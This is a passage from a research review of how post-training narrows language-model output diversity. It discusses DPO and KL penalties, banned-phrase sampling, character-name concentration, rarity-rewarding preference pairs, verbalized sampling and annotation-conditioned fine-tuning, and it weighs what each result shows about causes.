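All these measurements describe what a model does by default when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. A model with a narrow default might still produce something different on request. Dierking and colleagues measured default behaviour and behaviour on request separately in the cultural values experiments described earlier, in which they trained models to favour one side of everyday decisions.

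After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini chose the favoured side almost every time by default, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. But the penalty did affect how often the model could still take either side when told to. It could do so on more than 80% of the questions at $\beta = 2$, but on less than 25% at $\beta = 0.05$, which is in the range that Slocum and colleagues call typical.

SFT could do even more damage. Llama 3.1 could take either side on 88% of multiple-choice questions before training and on 0.9% afterwards. But when the models were told to take the opposing side in their own words, their answers still leaned towards that side, averaging 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, down from 6.3 before training. The extra training in recognising each side's answers raised the multiple-choice figure to 95%, while the models still chose the favoured side 90% of the time by default.

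Karouzos and colleagues tried to recover diversity by stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered. They report that this didn't work on any task, but judging by their own figures, it seems to have worked for summaries. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22, not far below the base model's 0.28. The summaries also got much worse, with the judge preferring them to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%.

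The experiments by Dierking and colleagues are also the most direct test of how disagreement in the data affects a model's defaults. In the RLHF runs, reward models learned from labels that favoured one side 100–0, 75–25 or 55–45. With the weakest KL penalty, the language models then chose that side on 92%, 93% and 70% of questions respectively, so having a quarter of the labels favour the other side did not lower that share.

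This happened because, with labels split 75–25, the reward models learned a general preference for the majority side. Each training question had only one label, so a model could learn which side was the majority only from how often each side was chosen across many questions. In every run, the reward model preferred the majority side on at least 83% of new questions.

If this holds for style, a filter that turned a 75–25 majority into a unanimous one would barely change the trained model, but filtering a near tie could change it more. Keeping only unanimous votes from three annotators would turn a 55–45 split into about 65–35, though Dierking and colleagues didn't test a split of that size. Their percentages are also rough, because many of the RLHF models put less than half of their probability on either of the two answer letters.

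### The base model as a standard

Karouzos and colleagues express every loss as a share of the base model's diversity, but the base model is clearly not an ideal. It solved 18% of the HumanEval problems and lost nearly every story comparison with the trained models. Off-topic responses raise the diversity score because they are far from the others in embedding distance, so restoring all of the base model's diversity would mean restoring those responses too.

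The sampling settings are a smaller concern. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model's embedding distance was 11% smaller at 0.6 than at 1.0, so the measured diversity losses are, if anything, too low.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure diversity as the effective number of valid responses a model gives, divided by the number that exist. If a prompt has 20 valid answers and the model behaves as if it were choosing evenly among five of them, its diversity is 0.25. They found that valid and invalid tokens are mixed together far down a model's ranking of possible next tokens. Raising the temperature therefore moves much of the probability to invalid text, which measures based on words or embeddings can wrongly count as diversity.

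Their definition treats all valid responses as equally desirable. That seems right for a request to name a random city, which GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered with "Valparaíso, Chile". It seems wrong for a survey question, because people's answers are rarely spread evenly and the distribution of human answers, which Skobelev and colleagues use, is a better target. Neither standard quite fits a request for a joke about coffee, because a user who asks for a second joke wants one that is different and still funny, and may not care how often other people tell it.

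None of these standards can isolate the effect of human agreement, because each new stage of training changes both the data and the method. A fair test would train two copies of one SFT checkpoint, one on all the annotators' votes and the other on only the votes that pass an agreement filter. Researchers could run this test on the individual votes from HelpSteer2, and would need to check how generic the two models' responses are as well as how diverse.

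## Taboo lists, rarity bonuses and prompting for language models

Developers can try to make a model's output more varied without knowing what narrowed it. Two of their methods, a list of banned words and a bonus for rare answers, resemble ideas from the ESP game. Others change the prompt or the fine-tuning data.

### Banned phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) choose which phrases to ban by comparing a model's writing with human text. They generate 2,000 pieces of creative writing with the model and divide the frequency of each word, and of each two- or three-word sequence, by its frequency in human text. They ignore very common words when counting sequences. The most overused phrases go on the list. In the writing of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common as in human text, and the name "Elara" was 85,513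 times as common.

Taboo words in the ESP game were often ordinary ones like "man". This list instead contains phrases that people seldom write but the model uses in many kinds of stories, so banning them targets one symptom of generic writing fairly directly.

The simplest way to ban a phrase is to stop the model from writing the phrase's first token, but this also blocks other words that start with that token. If the model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way stops it from writing anything that starts with the token "cat". Paech and colleagues' program waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, and draws again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely. The number $s$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the ban.

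Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. At some point the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely word, "mural", a probability of 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the program cuts "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is then about 5% as likely as "tapestry", which is below the program's cut-off of 10%, so the model still writes "tapestry". In a story where a dozen other words would do, the same penalty would usually keep the word out.

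At full strength, the program removed every banned phrase without lowering the quality of Gemma's writing, as scored by another language model. But it backtracked so often that generation was 69% to 96% slower, depending on the length of the list.

Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the model to avoid the phrases. Each time the program goes back, it produces a training example. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the acceptable ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the scores of the acceptable tokens until they exceed the rejected token's score by a set margin, while a penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. With 2,000 banned phrases, this training made the phrases 92% less frequent and hardly changed the quality score, which went from 67.8 to 68.9 out of 100. Ordinary DPO on the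 same examples made the phrases 82% less frequent and lowered the quality score to 63.0.

The trained models' vocabulary was about as varied as the original model's, with 95% to 101% of its lexical diversity. This measure can't show whether the phrases the models wrote in place of the banned ones were any fresher. The software's settings file allows further rounds of banning to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first.

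In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured which character names replace banned ones. They had 20 models write stories from sets of five pictures or words, and calculated the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, which averaged 7.3%. They then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them.

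The probability fell to about 1.6%, but most of what remained came from newly overused names. Gemma began naming characters "Hemlock", and a version of Gemma that Paech and colleagues had trained to avoid overused phrases turned to "Fitzwilliam". Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and conclude that banned lists only move the concentration elsewhere. Their own figures suggest the lists work better than that, since the new names replaced only about a sixth of the repetition that the ban removed.

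The new names were also odder. The share of characters whose first name appears in an official register fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German stories. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it used "Zorvath" 78 times.

It is less clear whether models turn to near-synonyms when developers ban ordinary phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that a ban on "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer", much as players of the ESP game typed "guy" when "man" was taboo, but they didn't test this. Paech and colleagues cite a comparison of word-banning methods in which models got round the bans with small spelling changes or closely related word forms.

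A list that is updated from the model's output works better. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method, the model writes a story with blanks for the names and then proposes five sets of names, each with a probability. A program picks the most likely set in which every name makes up less than 2% of the names in both the model's ordinary stories and the current batch. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, and the names stayed much closer to real ones. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the frequency check, since leaving blanks and drawing from five proposed sets reduced repetition by 89% without it.

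### Rewarding rare responses

In Jain and Parkes's model of the ESP game, players earned the bonus for a rare word only if their partner typed it too. A developer training a language model can reward rarity without requiring a match. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing which responses go into a preference pair. The training is ordinary DPO, whereas Slocum and colleagues' entropy remedy changes the objective.

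When developers build DPO pairs with a reward model, they usually take the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Lanchantin and colleagues instead form one group of responses with rewards close to the highest and another with rewards close to the lowest, where "close" means within a chosen percentage of the gap between the two. They then take the rarest response in the high group as the preferred one and the most common in the low group as the rejected one. One of their measures of rarity is how improbable the response is under the model.

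Here are five responses to a request for a joke about coffee, with invented rewards and probabilities.

| Response | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee that got mugged | 9.0 | 40% |
| A latte goes to therapy because it has too much foam to deal with | 8.2 | 10% |
| Cold brew is coffee that took a gap year | 7.6 | 1% |
| "Coffee is a popular hot drink." | 5.2 | 5% |
| A garbled sentence | 4.0 | 0.1% |

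Ordinary selection trains the model to prefer the mugged coffee joke to the garbled sentence, which makes the model's most common joke even more common. The rewards span 5 points, so at a setting of 30% the high group contains every response within 1.5 points of the top. These are the three jokes, and the cold brew joke is the rarest. The low group contains the last two responses, of which the remark about a popular hot drink is more common. The model therefore learns to prefer the cold brew joke to a platitude. At 20%, the cold brew joke is no longer in the high group, and the model learns to prefer the latte joke to the garbled sentence.

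The quality of the rewards limits how well the method works. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models overrate vague answers. If the high-reward group contains only vague answers, the method selects the rarest of them.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 times, for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. More than a tenth of the people were called Astrid. The reward in this task checked only the format, so every well-formed answer scored the same and the method preferred rare answers to common ones. Their percentages imply that the original model gave about 1,100 distinct values per attribute. It gave about 850 after DPO on pairs chosen by format alone, with new responses sampled throughout training, and about 5,400 after the same training with rare answers preferred, with no loss on a separate quality score.

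For the next task, the models listed five words that could feature in a story with a given title. At the 30% setting, the lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than those from a model trained with ordinary DPO, and the reward was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this in their abstract as an increase in "story diversity", but the figure is for lists of five words. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, these contained about 15% more distinct words than stories written from the DPO model's lists.

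Chung and colleagues proposed a related method in a 2025 paper on creative writing. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), they add deviation terms to the DPO objective to retain variation. Deviation is how far a response differs from the other responses to its prompt, so an unusual response that annotators preferred can count for more in training than a conventional one. Like Slocum and colleagues' remedy, the method can't recover choices that an agreement filter has already removed.

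### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for, say, five responses, each with its probability, instead of one response. They reason that a model that concentrates on its most likely output will do so for any prompt, but that the prompt determines which output is most likely. So a model that keeps telling the same joke when asked for one about coffee should list five different jokes when asked for five with their probabilities.

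When asked to name a US state, a model said California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed states with probabilities, those probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of training text.

The table compares three ways of getting 30 responses to a creative-writing prompt. Measured diversity is the embedding distance described in the previous section, given as a percentage and averaged over several models. For the human ratings, people scored pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

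| | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, measured diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, measured diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, measured diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking the model for a list of responses with their probabilities raised measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced between 59% and 89% of each gain. In a list, the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. Human ratings give stronger evidence that the probabilities help, at least for poems and stories, where a plain list made little difference.

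Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. They asked models to list every answer they could think of, with or without probabilities, then added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. For 50 answers to open-ended prompts, Llama 8B scored 10.0% with a plain list and 9.2% with probabilities, while GPT-4o scored 11.0% and 8.7%. On questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America, asking for probabilities raised Llama's score very slightly and lowered GPT-4o's.

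The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses at a time. Liu, Xu and colleagues asked for as many as possible, which already pushes a model well past its most likely answers. Many of their prompts also called for short answers, such as a title for a memoir, so their result may not apply to whole stories. Both teams found that asking for a list works better than asking for one answer repeatedly, so they disagree only about whether the probabilities add anything.

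Asking for a list of answers can lower their quality. When Liu, Xu and colleagues asked for all the answers at once, the number of distinct answers among 50 doubled from about 14 to 28 for a model picked at random, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers got worse further down the list. Zhang and colleagues also found some loss of quality with both plain lists and lists with probabilities, though less in larger models, and asking the model to reason first avoided it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested lists with probabilities on two small models, but not plain lists. Diversity rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and quality scores also rose.

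### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

A prompt can only bring out variety that training has left in the model. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that asking for several stories in one conversation made the stories more varied, but still much less varied than the base model's stories. They attribute the lost variety to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on narrow examples. In their experiments, the more SFT examples a model learned from, the less varied its stories became.

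Suppose a base model would set 5% of its stories about the sea in a lighthouse, but 60% of the sea stories in the SFT examples are set in one. Ordinary SFT teaches the model both to write good stories and to set 60% of its sea stories in a lighthouse. Springer and colleagues try to teach the model to write good stories without teaching it to use lighthouses that often.

They start during pretraining, by putting a short description in front of each document, with entries such as "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". The base model learns to write varied descriptions and texts that fit them. In SFT, each example consists of a prompt, a description and a response, but the training objective counts only the tokens of the response. The model therefore learns how to write about a lighthouse when the description mentions one, but gets no direct training in choosing lighthouses.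 When it answers a new prompt, it writes a description first and then a response to match. In symbols, the aim is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ is the description, $R$ is the base model's distribution over descriptions, and $Q$ is the way of responding that SFT teaches.

To measure diversity, Springer and colleagues had a language model label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, then calculated how evenly the labels were spread. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained with descriptions kept about 85% of the diversity that ordinary SFT removed. The method also gave more variety than ordinary SFT on three other sets of prompts, and a better trade-off between variety and quality. But the developer has to add descriptions to the pretraining data, so nobody can apply the method to a finished model.

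Xu and colleagues change the SFT examples instead. They collect responses from several models and keep a varied set for each prompt. They also add random noise to a few input tokens, so that the model learns to give different responses for different noise. With Qwen2.5 7B on story prompts, ordinary SFT scored 30.9 for diversity and 43.7 for quality. Using varied examples without the noise raised diversity to 40.1 but lowered quality to 41.8. Adding the noise raised diversity only slightly, to 41.4, but raised quality to 51.0.

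### Whether a remedy identifies the cause

In the invented table of coffee jokes, the model produces the mugged-coffee joke 40 times as often as the cold brew joke. The SFT examples may have made it 10 times as common and the annotators' choices multiplied that by 4, or the SFT examples may have contributed a factor of 4 and an agreement filter a factor of 10. In either case, a rarity bonus strong enough to divide the ratio by 40 would make the two jokes equally common, so its success is not evidence for or against agreement incentives or any other particular cause.

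Zhang and colleagues present verbalized sampling as a response to typicality bias, but their explanation of why it works requires only that the model concentrates on its most likely output, whatever the cause. Its success does show that a good deal of variety survives training. With the Tulu 3 models, which start from a Llama base model, the diversity of poems requested one at a time fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it was still about 30% after DPO.

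The comparison runs in these studies provide better evidence about causes than the remedies do. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with invented people, a rule that checked the format determined the DPO pairs, so no annotator's taste or wish to agree could have affected them. The number of distinct answers still fell by about a fifth, even though more than twice as many answers were well formed.

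Springer and colleagues' method also gives better evidence about causes than a rarity bonus does, because it removes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of SFT in place. Most of the loss disappeared when SFT no longer taught the model which subjects to choose, which suggests that the narrow examples caused it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This evidence points to causes other than agreement, but none of these studies varied how developers pay, select or filter annotators.

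### Varied responses can still be generic

Lanchantin and colleagues print the words that two models listed over 16 attempts for the title "The Eyes of the World". The model trained with ordinary DPO used 31 different words, most often "witness" and "global", with "gaze" and "watchful" also common. The model trained to prefer rare responses used 58, including "ominous", "enigmatic", "ethereal" and "destiny". Many of these 58 words would suit almost any fantasy novel, whereas "gaze" and "watchful" relate to eyes, so the more varied model may be the more generic one by the definition used here.

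In Zhang and colleagues' examples, verbalized sampling made the plots more varied. Asked directly for stories that begin "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who has left her partner. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the end of the universe and a DJ who collapses at his turntables. But the story about the universe opens with the last star that "flickered out", and Paech and colleagues found "flickered" on 98.5% of models' lists of overused words, more than any other word.

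Readers' judgements of single responses are scarce. In a small test by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, three readers, one of them an author, compared ordinary stories with stories whose names came from the new method. Ten comparisons produced a majority, and in 7 of them it judged the ordinary story more creative, which could easily be chance. The result was more encouraging for *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), which trains a model to mark off passages in which it writes more as a base model would. Annotators rated its output more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of cases. However, a creative response isn't necessarily specific to its prompt, since a surprising image can be just as surprising in any other story.

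Harris's test of the ESP game's labels would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show people a response without its prompt, together with ten similar prompts, and ask which one it answers. People would have to guess if the response were a generic tip such as "Set yourself small goals". They would pick the right prompt more often if a remedy made each response more specific, but not if it only made responses differ from one another.
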